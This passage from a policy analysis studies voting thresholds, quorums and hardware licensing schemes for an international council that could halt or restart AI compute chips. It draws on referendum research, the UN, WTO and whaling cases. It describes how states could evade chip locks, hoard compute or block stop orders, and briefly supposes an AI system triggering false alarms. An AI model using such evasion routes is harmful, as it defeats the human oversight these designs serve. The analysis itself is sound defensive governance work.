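With ten members present, requiring eight yes votes cuts the chance of a justified halt by more than half. It also cuts the chance of a wrongful halt from 0.6% to less than 0.01%, but a missed halt is probably the larger risk in an emergency. With fewer than ten members present, the council cannot act under the participation quorum but still has a small chance of acting under the approval quorum.

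Founders could avoid most of this problem by making unintentional absences rare. The UN Charter requires every member of the Security Council to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. A chip council could add secure remote voting and deputies who may vote if they cannot reach their governments. An approval quorum would then deal with deliberate absences.

### Boycotts in referendums

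Most research on quorums concerns referendums, where opponents of a reform can ask their supporters to stay at home. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two campaigns, one for a reform and one for the status quo, that spend money to get their supporters to the polls. Under a participation quorum, the status quo campaign can save its money and hope that too few people vote. The table gives the paper's numerical example, in which the two sides start out evenly matched.

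| Required turnout | Who campaigns | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than about 16% | both sides | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | reformers only | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | reformers only | 35% | 43% |
| more than about 49% | neither side | 0% | 0% |

In Herrera and Mattozzi's model of referendums, a turnout requirement of 40% reduces expected turnout from 50% to 35%, which is too low to meet the requirement. They call this the quorum paradox. A quorum also does not always protect the status quo. A requirement of 25% makes the reform more likely to pass, because its opponents stop campaigning and its supporters try harder.

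In 1997, Oregon began to require a 50% turnout for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of this quorum. Half of the 141 would have passed even if enough extra people had voted to meet the quorum and all of them had voted no.

The effect on turnout is large in Europe as well. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2008) studied every referendum held in EU countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that a participation quorum raises abstention by more than ten percentage points. *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) warns that quorums can also compromise the secret ballot and expose voters to pressure. When opponents boycott a vote, anyone who goes to the polls is probably a supporter. A chip council that used secret ballots to shield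 small states from retaliation would have the same problem, because a state's attendance would reveal its position.

Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, prove that voters who know which result they want never gain by abstaining under an approval quorum. Under a participation quorum, they find that a minority can save the status quo by staying at home, and that a majority can lose by staying at home if the reformers can meet the quorum without them. A majority that stays at home entirely cannot lose this way when the quorum is at least half the electorate. Under a two-thirds quorum, it can therefore happen only if part of the majority votes, as in the 7 to 3 example.

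Maniquet and Morelli's model describes a large electorate whose exact size is unknown, unlike a council of 15. But an approval quorum keeps its advantage in a small group, because staying away cannot remove a yes vote. Maniquet and Morelli also note that Herrera and Mattozzi saw no substantial difference between the two kinds of quorum. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model, campaigns determine who votes. On a council, each government decides for itself whether to attend, so Maniquet and Morelli's model of individual voters fits better.

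The closest evidence for a small council comes from a laboratory experiment. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, put 216 students at Heidelberg into groups of nine for 48 rounds of voting. Each round, a computer assigned every student to the side of change or the side of the status quo. Students who voted paid a varying cost and received a small bonus, and students won a much larger sum if their side won. Some rounds had no quorum rule, some required at least four participants, and others required at least three votes for change.

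When supporters of the status quo expected a clear majority, they voted 66% of the time without a quorum, 58% with the approval quorum and 39% with the participation quorum. Only the participation quorum made outright boycotts more common. It also made the side with less support more likely to win in every case. The status quo's chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points when most of the group wanted change, and fell by 5 points when most wanted the status quo. The approval quorum raised the status quo's chance by about 4 points in every case.

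An earlier experiment by the same team had found boycotts under approval quorums too, but they disappeared in the later one, when students received the bonus for voting. Delegates are paid to attend meetings, so the later experiment is probably the better guide. However, the students changed sides from round to round, so they had little chance to organize. Six governments could plan a boycott weeks ahead and would probably carry it out more effectively.

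Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also tested a *rejection quorum*, under which four votes against change defeated it even if the other five students voted for it. The rule encouraged supporters of the status quo to vote when they expected to be in the minority, and raised their chance of winning by 7 to 18 percentage points. If the founders of a chip council want any six members to be able to block a decision, a rejection quorum of six would openly give them that power. The six would have to attend and vote no, so members who were absent by accident would not count toward the six.

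### The Soviet boycott of 1950

In January 1950 the Soviet Union began a boycott of the UN Security Council, which had refused to give China's seat to the new communist government in Beijing. The Soviet delegate was still away when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. Two days later, the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack.

The Council then had 11 members. A resolution needed seven yes votes and failed if a permanent member vetoed it. This one received exactly seven, with Yugoslavia voting no and Egypt and India not taking part. A Soviet veto would have defeated it. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, and the United States soon took its further proposals on Korea to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

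The Soviet government called the resolution invalid because the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members and one had been absent. The Council treated absence like abstention, which it no longer counted as a veto.

The Soviet boycott of the UN Security Council in 1950 failed because the Council used an approval quorum, which required seven votes in favor but no minimum attendance. The Soviet Union therefore gained nothing by leaving, and it gave up its veto while it was away. A treaty that gives some states a veto over chip decisions should specify whether an absent state keeps it. Otherwise, members could argue about whether a halt is valid while the chips are still running.

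### A court without judges

A government can also disable a body by keeping its seats empty. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel rules on a trade dispute and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body. This body has seven members, three of whom serve on each case, under the rule quoted in *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's economy ministry (METI). Appointments need consensus among the WTO's member states, and the United States blocked new ones, accusing the Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate. Two terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member when three were needed to hear an appeal. That member, Zhao Hong, finished her term the following year, according to Wu's *‘Painful’ exit of Chinese member leaves WTO appeals body without a judge*.

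Six years later, the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body were still empty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling them, and the United States again refused. This was the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Governments still bring disputes to the WTO, and its head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, insists that the system functions. But she concedes in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) that an appeal now "goes into the void". A government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear it. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026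 after a ruling on its own tax credits, while also blocking appointments to that body for the 95th time. China, Brazil, the European Union and some other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration instead.

The proposed superintelligence agency could have a similar problem. Five of the ten elected seats on its council come up for election each year. If a dispute prevented one election and the outgoing members left, ten members would remain. The draft treaty sets the quorum at two thirds of the council but doesn't say whether empty seats count. If they do, the quorum would still be ten, and any one member could prevent a quorum by staying away. If they don't, the quorum would fall to seven, and four votes could carry a decision for the whole world. The treaty could avoid both problems by keeping outgoing members in office until their successors take over.

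### Absence in a renewal vote

Because absence favors the default, a participation quorum lets a minority keep the chips running in a halting vote or stop them in a renewal vote. Suppose the council of 15 needs ten members present, and six stay away:

- In a halting vote, nine members want a halt and the six do not. The council has no quorum, so the chips keep running.
- In a renewal vote, nine members want to continue and the six want a halt. The council has no quorum, so the authorization expires and the chips stop.

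If eight yes votes were enough and no minimum attendance applied, the nine members would win both times. Stopping the chips in a renewal vote would then take eight absences or refusals, and even accidental absences would count.

A state that could block appointments to one of Buterin's three signing bodies until that body lost its quorum could also halt the world's compute without any vote on AI. If a halt instead required the bodies to vote for it, blocking appointments would prevent a halt for as long as the seats stayed empty.

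A state that boycotts a renewal vote normally stops its own chips along with everyone else's, which should discourage boycotts. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that has secretly bypassed the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable only other states' chips. Partly for this reason, they would let a smaller group of signers extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones, though this makes a different kind of cheating possible.

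### Two valid permissions at once

In the scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, chips carry a set of rules, and all the signers, probably major states or blocs, must approve any update. Each version of the rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version locks. To prevent a deadlock from locking every chip, a majority of the signers, or perhaps just one, could extend the old version.

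If evidence of a new danger led all the signers to approve stricter rules, one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules and load it onto chips in its own data centers. Those chips could not detect that stricter rules existed.

A high enough threshold can prevent this. Suppose any k of the n signers can approve either the stricter rules or an extension. Two groups of k signers produce 2k signatures, but there are only n members to provide them, so at least

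2k − n

members must belong to both groups. An honest member will not sign two conflicting versions for the same period. If up to f members might do so, the two versions cannot both be valid as long as 2k − n is greater than f. Computer scientists use the same overlap to keep copies of a database consistent when some of the machines may be faulty or hostile.

A rule that requires signatures from two of three signers can fail if one of them cheats. For example, A and B sign the stricter rules, and then B signs an extension of the old rules with C, who hasn't heard about the stricter ones. Both versions now have the required two signatures, although only B has cheated.

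With four signers and a threshold of three, any two valid groups share at least two members. If B is the only cheat, at least one shared member is honest and will refuse to sign both versions, so the two versions cannot both reach the threshold.

| Signatures needed | Members that any two valid groups must share | Cheats the rule can withstand | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
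| 3 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 of 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Requiring 3 of 4 members instead of 2 of 3 protects against one cheating member, and blocking a decision still takes two members. With 15 members, a two-thirds threshold protects against four cheating members, but a simple majority protects against none.

If new rules need a signatures from a group of n signers and an extension of the old rules needs b, at least a + b − n signers must sign both for both to pass. When all three signers must approve new rules but any one can extend the old ones, this overlap is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, so a single signer can cheat by signing both. Requiring two signatures for an extension raises the overlap to two, so one cheat is no longer enough. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, two of the three could then refuse to extend the rules until the third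 met their demands.

The overlap rule does not protect a complete halt in a renewal vote. Members cause such a halt by withholding signatures, so a secretly signed authorization has no other signed version to conflict with. Under a 3-of-4 rule, members A and B can halt the chips by refusing to sign. But if B secretly signs with C and D, those three have a valid authorization and can run their own chips while A's stand idle. Under a k-of-n rule where f members might cheat, n − k + 1 + f members must refuse to guarantee a halt. With one possible cheater in this example, that is three of the four.

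Aarne and Petrie also suggest technical safeguards. Chips could report which version they are running and refuse to return to an older one, but an owner might claim that some chips were lost in transit and move them to a secret data center. Each signer's key could be kept in a tamper-resistant processor that numbers its signatures and will not produce two that conflict, though how to build this is still an open research question. Buterin's option of requiring proof that signatures have appeared on a blockchain would address secrecy directly, because chips would reject an unpublished extension and the other members could see a published one.

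## Different thresholds for stopping and resuming

Suppose any 6 of 15 states can halt the governed chips, which is the threshold that suited a council for which a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a wrongful one. If restarting takes a simple majority of 8, six worried states can halt the chips one week and the other nine can restart them the next. This cycle could repeat all year without any state changing its position.

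### Three cases

Let s be the number of votes that stop the chips and r the number that restart them, in a council of n members. If x members want a halt and the other n − x want the chips to run, a motion to halt passes when x is at least s. A motion to resume passes when n − x is at least r, which means that x is at most n − r. The result depends on the sum of the two thresholds:

- If s + r is n or less, both motions pass whenever x is between s and n − r, and the decision can flip back and forth.
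- If s + r is n + 1, exactly one motion passes for every value of x. Opinion alone decides, and it makes no difference whether the chips were running before.
- If s + r is n + 2 or more, neither motion passes when x is between n − r + 1 and s − 1. Whatever is already in force stays in force.

With 15 members and 6 votes to stop, resuming must therefore take at least 10 votes.

| Votes to resume | s + r | What happens |
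|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | If 6 or 7 members want a halt, both motions pass |
| 10 | 16 | The chips stop if 6 or more want a halt, and otherwise run |
| 12 | 18 | If 4 or 5 members want a halt, nothing changes |
| 15 | 21 | If 1 to 5 members want a halt, nothing changes |

If both thresholds are fixed numbers of yes votes, absences cannot make the decision flip back and forth while members' views stay the same, because 15 members cannot supply both 6 votes to halt and 10 to resume. Absences do make it more likely that neither threshold is met and the current state continues. If the thresholds were shares of the votes cast, a change in attendance could reverse a decision even though no member had changed its view.

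A plain renewal vote always falls into the middle case. The numbers of votes needed to continue and to halt add up to n + 1, and restarting after a lapse takes as many votes as continuing. A halt therefore lasts only while enough members keep refusing. If renewal takes 10 of 15 votes, six refusals stop the chips, but the chips run again as soon as one of the six gives in. Founders who want a halt to last must set a higher threshold for restoring a lapsed authorization than for renewing a valid one, such as 12 votes instead of 10.

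Buterin's three-signer scheme cannot raise the threshold for restarting compute, because restarting already takes all three signatures. Keeping compute off for the one to two years he has in mind would require at least one signer to refuse every week, under growing pressure from everyone who wanted the chips back. A treaty could help by setting a minimum length for a halt or requiring a fourth signature to restart compute afterward.

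### The price of a harder restart

The error rates from the earlier examples (a 70% chance of voting to halt when there is danger and 20% when there is none) illustrate the benefit of a higher threshold for resuming. Suppose six votes can stop the chips and the council votes every week on new evidence.

| Votes to resume | Chance that a needed halt ends within a year | Average length of a wrongful halt | Share of safe weeks spent halted |
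|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1.1 weeks | 6% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 1.5 weeks | 9% |
| 14 | 0.003% | 6 weeks | 27% |
| 15 | under 0.0001% | 28 weeks | 63% |

Raising the threshold for resuming from 10 votes to 12 makes a needed halt much more secure and prolongs a mistaken one by only a few days. Raising it beyond 12 adds almost no safety, and the council loses a lot of useful computing.

These figures assume that states vote each week based only on new evidence. In practice, if resuming takes 12 votes, any four states can prolong the halt to seek concessions. The others would be under pressure to concede, leave the treaty or break the locks, and that pressure would grow with each month of the halt.

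### The value of waiting

Someone considering an irreversible investment should sometimes wait even when investing now looks profitable, because later evidence may show that it isn't. Suppose resuming would bring a benefit of 10 if the halted systems are safe and a harm of 100 if they are dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Resuming now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

on average. A year's delay cuts the benefit to 9. If research during that year settles whether the systems are dangerous, the council resumes only if they are safe, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. If the year teaches the council nothing and it resumes anyway, waiting is worth only 3.55.

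On these numbers, waiting is better if there is at least a 19% chance that the year will settle the question. A complete halt makes that less likely, because nobody can test the largest systems while the chips are off. The council would learn more from a halt that still allowed safety tests on the chips.

A group that votes has the further problem that each member has to guess what the others will do later. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study voters who can start a project now or vote on it again in a second period. Once started, the project cannot be stopped. In each period it costs every voter the same amount and brings a benefit of 1 to some of them. At the first vote, voters know whether they would benefit in the first period but not whether they would benefit in the second.

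If voters had only one chance to decide, a simple majority would be best. If they can wait, the best threshold is between 7/11 (63.6%) and two thirds, assuming each voter has an even chance of benefiting and every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For 15 voters, that means 10 votes. When waiting is possible, a simple majority is the worst rule, worse even than unanimity.

A low threshold encourages voters to rush into projects. Suppose a project costs each voter 0.78 per period. A voter who benefits today gains 0.22 now but expects to lose 0.28 in the second period, a total loss of 0.06, and so ought to reject it. But if 8 of 15 votes are enough, the others may well start the project in the second period anyway. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.09, which is worse than 0.06, so the voter votes yes now. With a threshold of 10, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 0.01,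 and the voter votes no.

Governments could reason the same way during a halt. A state that expects the others to restart the chips next year has a motive to vote for restarting them now, even if it thinks the risk is too high, because it would at least have the benefits for longer.

Messner and Polborn's model gives more support to making restarts hard than to making stops easy. In one extension, voters can sometimes cancel a project in the second period, and canceling takes the same majority as starting. For groups of 31 or more, the best threshold remains between 7/11 and three quarters if cancellation is possible at most half the time, and their calculations for 51 voters suggest that it stays there when cancellation is possible more often. A council of 15 that copied this rule would need 10 or 11 votes to resume and the same number to stop. But the model leaves out catastrophes. A project's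 largest possible harm is about the same size as its largest possible benefit, so there is no special reason to make stopping easy.

The result also holds only if voters are unsure of their future interests. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold falls toward a simple majority as voters' present and future interests become more alike. Countries with large AI industries already have a good idea of what they would lose from a halt, although no country knows how dangerous the next systems will be.

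When the two periods can have different thresholds, Messner and Polborn find it best to keep the first close to a simple majority and set the second at 7/11 or more. Voters then have less reason to put off a good project, since it will be harder to pass later. They doubt that most bodies could use such a rule, because someone would have to judge whether a proposal was really new. A motion to restart the chips would be easy to recognize. But if six states could stop the chips, letting only eight restart them on the first vote would bring back the switching between stopping and restarting.

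### When one choice is final

*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. If voters decide to remain, they can reverse that decision at the next vote, but a decision to leave is final. In each period, a random share of voters would gain from leaving in the short term, and the rest would lose. If losers usually outnumber winners and voters care enough about the future, all voters, including those who would gain today, agree that it is best never to leave.

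Under a simple majority, the voters may leave even though they would all prefer never to leave. A voter who expects the others to choose leaving within a few periods sees little point in holding out and takes the short-term gain now. If every voter expects this, the expectation comes true. The voters could also settle on never leaving, but no single voter can bring that about.

A high enough threshold for leaving rules out the bad outcome. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, 43% of voters would gain from leaving in an average period, and a payoff in the next period is worth 90% as much as one now. The threshold then has to be about 78%, so 12 of 15 votes would be enough. They also find that a threshold that is too low can do far more damage than one that is too high. As voters put more weight on the future, the loss from a threshold that is too low can grow without limit. Where leaving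 is usually worthwhile, the loss from one that is too high stays below the most a voter can gain in a single period.

Running a dangerous AI system may be irreversible, which argues for a chip council to set a high threshold for resuming. The argument is weaker for most decisions to resume, since the council could undo them a week later, and stronger for acts such as publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall. It can also count against making a halt easy to impose. If six states can impose a halt that takes 14 votes to lift, the halt itself is close to irreversible and, by the same reasoning, should be hard to impose.

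Moldovanu and Rosar also analyze a rule under which either side wins permanently if its margin is large enough, and otherwise the electorate votes again. If never leaving is the best outcome and the future matters enough, the rule produces that outcome whatever margin it requires. In a chip council, a large enough vote against resuming would turn a halt into a permanent ban, and few governments would want a single vote to bind them forever on systems that nobody has built yet.

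### A halt that may never end

If resuming is difficult, states may also be reluctant to vote for a halt they want. In *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study players whose preferences change over time and whose last agreement stays in force until they reach a new one. In their basic model, two players choose repeatedly between two policies, and both must agree to any change. A player may therefore reject a change it currently favors, because the other player could later refuse to change back.

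The effect can be very large. Suppose one bloc of states leans toward halting and another toward running the chips. News shifts both blocs' views by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, and each bloc gives the next period 90% as much weight as the current one. The table shows solutions to the equations in the working version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), for two sizes of lean, using the least polarized stable outcome.

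| How far each bloc leans | How often their current views conflict | How often their votes conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 31% | more than 99.9% |

Each bloc expects some disagreement, so it defends the policy it wants in force when the blocs disagree. This makes disagreement more common, which gives each bloc more reason to defend its preferred policy. The process settles down with a lean of 0.3 but ends in gridlock with a lean of 0.4, even though both blocs would agree on what to do in more than two periods out of three.

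Dziuda and Loeper show that the distortion disappears when the same player decides changes in both directions. Suppose a council has 15 states, ranked from most to least worried, and needs 6 votes to stop and 10 to resume. The sixth most worried state then has the deciding vote on both motions. It can always reverse its decision, so it has no reason to vote against its current view. The same is true whenever the two thresholds add up to one more than the number of states. If resuming takes 12 votes, the sixth most worried state still decides whether to stop, but the fourth most worried decides whether to resume. The sixth may then oppose a halt that it wants today because the fourth might later refuse to end it.

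The working version has a three-player example that fits an easy stop and a hard restart, if we treat its two policies as running the chips and halting them. Under a simple majority, the chips would run 69% of the time. If any two players could start a halt but all three had to agree to end it, the chips would run 55% of the time with everyone voting on their current views. When players look ahead, however, the chips run 99.96% of the time, because the middle player almost never risks starting a halt. Both rules require two votes to start a halt, so in this example, making halts harder to end is enough to nearly eliminate them.

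Such extreme results depend on players being patient and unable to pay each other to agree. Players who are patient enough can end up in gridlock even when their preferences are almost the same. News in the example also follows a normal distribution, so shocks large enough to overcome the middle player's reluctance are extremely rare. Clear evidence of an approaching catastrophe might be such a shock, but a council would probably see far more ambiguous test results, which would not be large enough. A similar effect appears in the lawmaking model in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), where strategic polarization grows as an institution requires more consensus.

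### The whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. The change needed three quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of 32, and lifting the moratorium takes the same majority. Under this rule, a council of 15 would need 12 votes to halt compute and 12 to resume it. The existing policy would stay in place whenever between 4 and 11 members wanted a halt.

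The decision did not describe the moratorium as permanent. It required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting other catch limits. In 1994 the Commission accepted a cautious method, developed by its scientists, for calculating how many whales hunters could take, but it has never used the method to set commercial catch limits. The halt continued even after members had much of the evidence they had asked for.

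In 2006 the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that its moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary, but ending the moratorium required three quarters of the votes. In 2018 it rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. The majority was about 60% of the votes cast, too few to adopt the moratorium if it had not already existed. The moratorium remained in force because neither side had the three quarters needed to change the policy.

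Countries that wanted to hunt whales found other ways to do so. The whaling convention lets a member exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days, which Norway did before resuming commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

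A chip council with one shared signature could not offer such exits, because authorizing one country's chips would unlock everyone's. Governments that wanted to resume would have to wait or defeat the locks. They would also have much more at stake than the whaling countries did, so a halt on AI compute probably would not survive 40 years of stalemate as the whaling moratorium has. Still, the moratorium gave several whale populations time to grow, and it might have ended in 2006 if a simple majority could have lifted it.

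### Halts that expire

Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a decision on a fixed date unless the members act again. A state can then vote for a halt without fearing that a few others will keep it going forever. This reverses the usual renewal vote, since the halt needs votes to continue and the chips start running again without them.

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the American law professor Bruce Ackerman, proposes requiring increasingly large legislative majorities to extend a state of emergency. The aim is to let governments respond to terrorist attacks without keeping their emergency powers afterward. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two months with a simple majority, for two more with 60%, for two more with 70%, and after that for two months at a time with 80%.

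The table applies this to 15 states that each recognize a lasting danger 70% of the time.

| Extension | Votes needed | Members who can end the halt | Chance that a needed halt survives this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 95% |
| Second | 9 | 7 | 83% |
| Third | 11 | 5 | 43% |
| Fourth | 12 | 4 | 13% |

A year-long halt needs six extensions and, on these numbers, would get all six about 1% of the time. If each extension needed only a simple majority, it would get all six 74% of the time. Ackerman's rule suits a power that becomes harder to justify as the emergency fades. A dangerous AI system might be just as dangerous after eight months, and four members could then end the halt. The rule would work better if growing evidence of danger persuaded the doubters.

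South Africa's constitution has a milder version. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last at most three months. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%, which is 240 of 400. In the council of 15, the first extension would need 8 votes and later ones 9, and a needed halt would have a 62% chance of lasting a year.

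During the Covid-19 pandemic, the South African government declared a state of disaster under an ordinary law instead of using section 37. That law let a minister extend the measures month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and the state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. Unlike a state of emergency under section 37, it did not allow the government to suspend certain constitutional rights. But strict limits on one emergency power have little effect if the government can do most of what it wants under another.

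The draft treaty with a 15-member council and a two-thirds quorum also has an expiring restriction. Under *Article III*, the head of the agency can impose emergency limits alone, but they lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, and a tied vote doesn't count as approval. The article doesn't specify whether the head may immediately reimpose the same limits. The council could dismiss a head who kept doing so, but dismissal takes a two-thirds majority, so if all 15 members voted, six could keep the head in office even if the other nine had refused to extend the limits.

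### Stopping without the power to restart

Any expiring halt has this weakness if starting it takes fewer votes than extending it. If s votes start a halt and e votes extend it, opponents can end it with n − e + 1 votes, which replaces r in the earlier formula. When s is smaller than e, s + r is at most n and the decision can flip. For example, if starting a halt takes 6 votes and extending it takes 8, a group of six or seven states could not extend a halt but could start a new one each time the last expired.

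Some blockchain-based financial services separate the power to stop from the power to restart. Compound, a lending service, lets a small committee pause new loans and several other functions if someone discovers a flaw. Only a vote by holders of Compound's tokens can lift the pause, a process that takes about a week. Customers can still repay their loans and withdraw their money in the meantime. A thief who took over the committee could interrupt the service but could not use the pause power to reopen it while the flaw remained.

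Slow restarts cause disruption even when nobody objects to restarting. In August 2022 a faulty update to Compound's price data froze its market for ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Token holders did not object to the repair, but the market stayed frozen for about a week while the repair went through the voting procedure.

Compound's pause lasts until token holders lift it, whereas Lido's expires. Lido pools customers' ether and earns rewards by helping to run Ethereum. Any three of the six members of its emergency committee can pause withdrawals for a fixed period, originally six days, which gives token holders time to vote on a response. The committee can use each pause button only once and token holders must approve a new one, so a few people can't stop withdrawals over and over.

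A chip council could copy the single-use button by letting six states impose one short halt and requiring eight votes to extend it. At the error rates used above, if there were danger, the council would get the six votes to start a halt 99.6% of the time and the eight to extend it 95% of the time. If there were no danger, the council would start a halt 6% of the times it voted on one, and would extend fewer than one in 200 of those halts.

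The six states then couldn't order another short halt until the council restored their power to do so, and a real danger might appear in the meantime. A blockchain committee faces thieves who want to exploit a flaw before anybody notices it, but a chip council might face a government or an AI system that could set off a false alarm first and wait for the halt to expire.

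## Authorization that lapses unless renewed

Chips that need Buterin's weekly signatures stop if nobody acts, whereas chips under a temporary halt start again when it expires. A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop. Letting permission run out is therefore the only reliable way to switch it off remotely, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which belongs to the same series as Aarne and Petrie's report.

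An owner could block a veto in the same way. Suppose two of three signatures keep the chips running unless the third signer formally objects. The owner would load the two signatures and leave out the objection. A veto would work only if the other two signers honored it by withholding their signatures.

### One renewal

A weekly renewal could work like this:

1. Each signer decides, by its own internal voting rule, whether to approve the coming week. If it approves, it signs a message containing the new expiry date.
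2. The signers publish their signatures. Owners copy them to their chips over a network or on a physical drive, so a data center can stay off the internet.
3. Each chip compares the signatures with a stored list of keys. It ignores unknown signers, counts each signer once, and accepts the new date if enough signatures are valid.
4. An internal clock runs toward the expiry date. If no later date has arrived by then, the chip locks or falls back to restricted use.

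The third step follows sample code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another report in the series. The fourth step depends on a clock that the owner cannot tamper with. A digital signature stays valid forever, so an owner who could stop the clock could run the chip indefinitely on one old authorization.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an off-switch made of thousands of tiny circuits in each chip. To prevent the reuse of old licenses, each circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, which returns a license valid only for that number. The circuit then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Because each license works for only one circuit in one chip, the authorizer could refuse a single data center while licensing the others. Buterin's design prevents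 this by using one signature for all chips, but that signature can't be tied to a single circuit's random number, so the design needs a trustworthy clock or some other proof of the date to prevent reuse.

A license can also limit computation instead of time. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such a compute budget, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would allow either limit in licenses for existing chips. A budget is easier to hoard. If a chip receives enough allowance each week to run continuously but runs only half the time, it saves up 26 weeks' worth in a year and could keep running for six months after a halt. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests usage reports to detect hoarding, but a fixed expiry date would prevent it.

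### Accidental halts

In a renewal vote, a deadlock or a communications failure stops the chips just as a refusal does. If a signing council of 15 needs eight yes votes and splits 7 to 7 with one member absent, the chips stop even though only seven members wanted a halt.

Sabotage also becomes easier than forgery. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about forged licenses, but a forger trying to keep chips running during a halt would have to produce every signature the signers had withheld. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker could stop the chips just by keeping one signer offline on signing day.

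Signers will also miss dates by accident. Suppose each of three signers independently fails to deliver a signature in 1% of weeks. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the authorization then lapses in 2.97% of weeks, or about 1.5 times a year on average. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is 79%, compared with about 1.5% under a 2-of-3 rule.

These figures leave out mistaken refusals. If each signer also refuses by mistake in 1% of weeks, the yearly chance of a needless halt under the 3-of-3 rule rises to 96%. To keep the yearly chance of an accidental lapse at 5%, each signer could miss a weekly renewal date only about once in 58 years.

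Requiring only 2 of 3 signers loses much of its advantage if one breakdown can stop them all. If they all publish through one service that fails in one week in 1,000, the yearly chance of a lapse under this rule rises from 1.5% to 6.5%.

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an online election because one of its three trustees, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key to the results, as *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. Counting the votes required all three parts (a 3-of-3 rule), so that no two trustees could collude. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The association repeated the election and changed its rule to 2-of-3.

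A lost key could make the halt permanent for governed chips. The chips store the list of keys they accept, and changing that list takes a signed update. If the update needs all three signatures, nobody can replace the lost key. The founders could let the other two signers replace it, but those two could then override the third signer's refusal by declaring that signer's key lost. It would be safer for each signer to register a backup key in advance.

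The damage from a missed date also depends on whether chips accept a late signature. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, faced a similar problem with chips that prove their location by radio. Each successful check earns the chip a short license to run, which they call a lease. An earlier design erased the chip's key after one failed check. Since honest chips fail about one check in 1,000, it would eventually have disabled honest chips for good. With a lease, a failed check costs at most one lease period, because the chip resumes after the next success. (They tested the timing only in simulation, and they leave the length of the lease to policymakers.)

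With 1.5 lapses a year, chips lose a day and a half of computing if they accept late signatures and signers usually fix their problems within a day. They lose a week and a half if they have to wait for the next weekly renewal date.

### Longer terms and grace periods

With weekly signatures, a refusal can take up to seven days to have any effect. A signer that sees a danger the day after signing can't take its signature back and must wait six days for the chips to stop.

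With longer terms, there are fewer renewal dates to miss, but refusals to renew take longer to have effect. A *grace period* lets chips run for a while after a missed date. This has the same effect on the chip as a later expiry date, so a one-week term with a week of grace is a two-week term that the signers renew every week.

The table compares four schedules, again assuming that each signer misses 1% of its signing dates.

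| Signing dates | Each signature lasts | Accidental lapse within a year, 3 of 3 | Accidental lapse within a year, 2 of 3 | Delay before a refusal stops the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1 week | 79% | 1.5% | up to 7 days |
| Weekly | 2 weeks | 1.5% | under 0.001% | 7 to 14 days |
| Monthly | 1 month | 30% | 0.4% | up to a month |
| Every three months | 3 months | 11% | 0.1% | up to three months |

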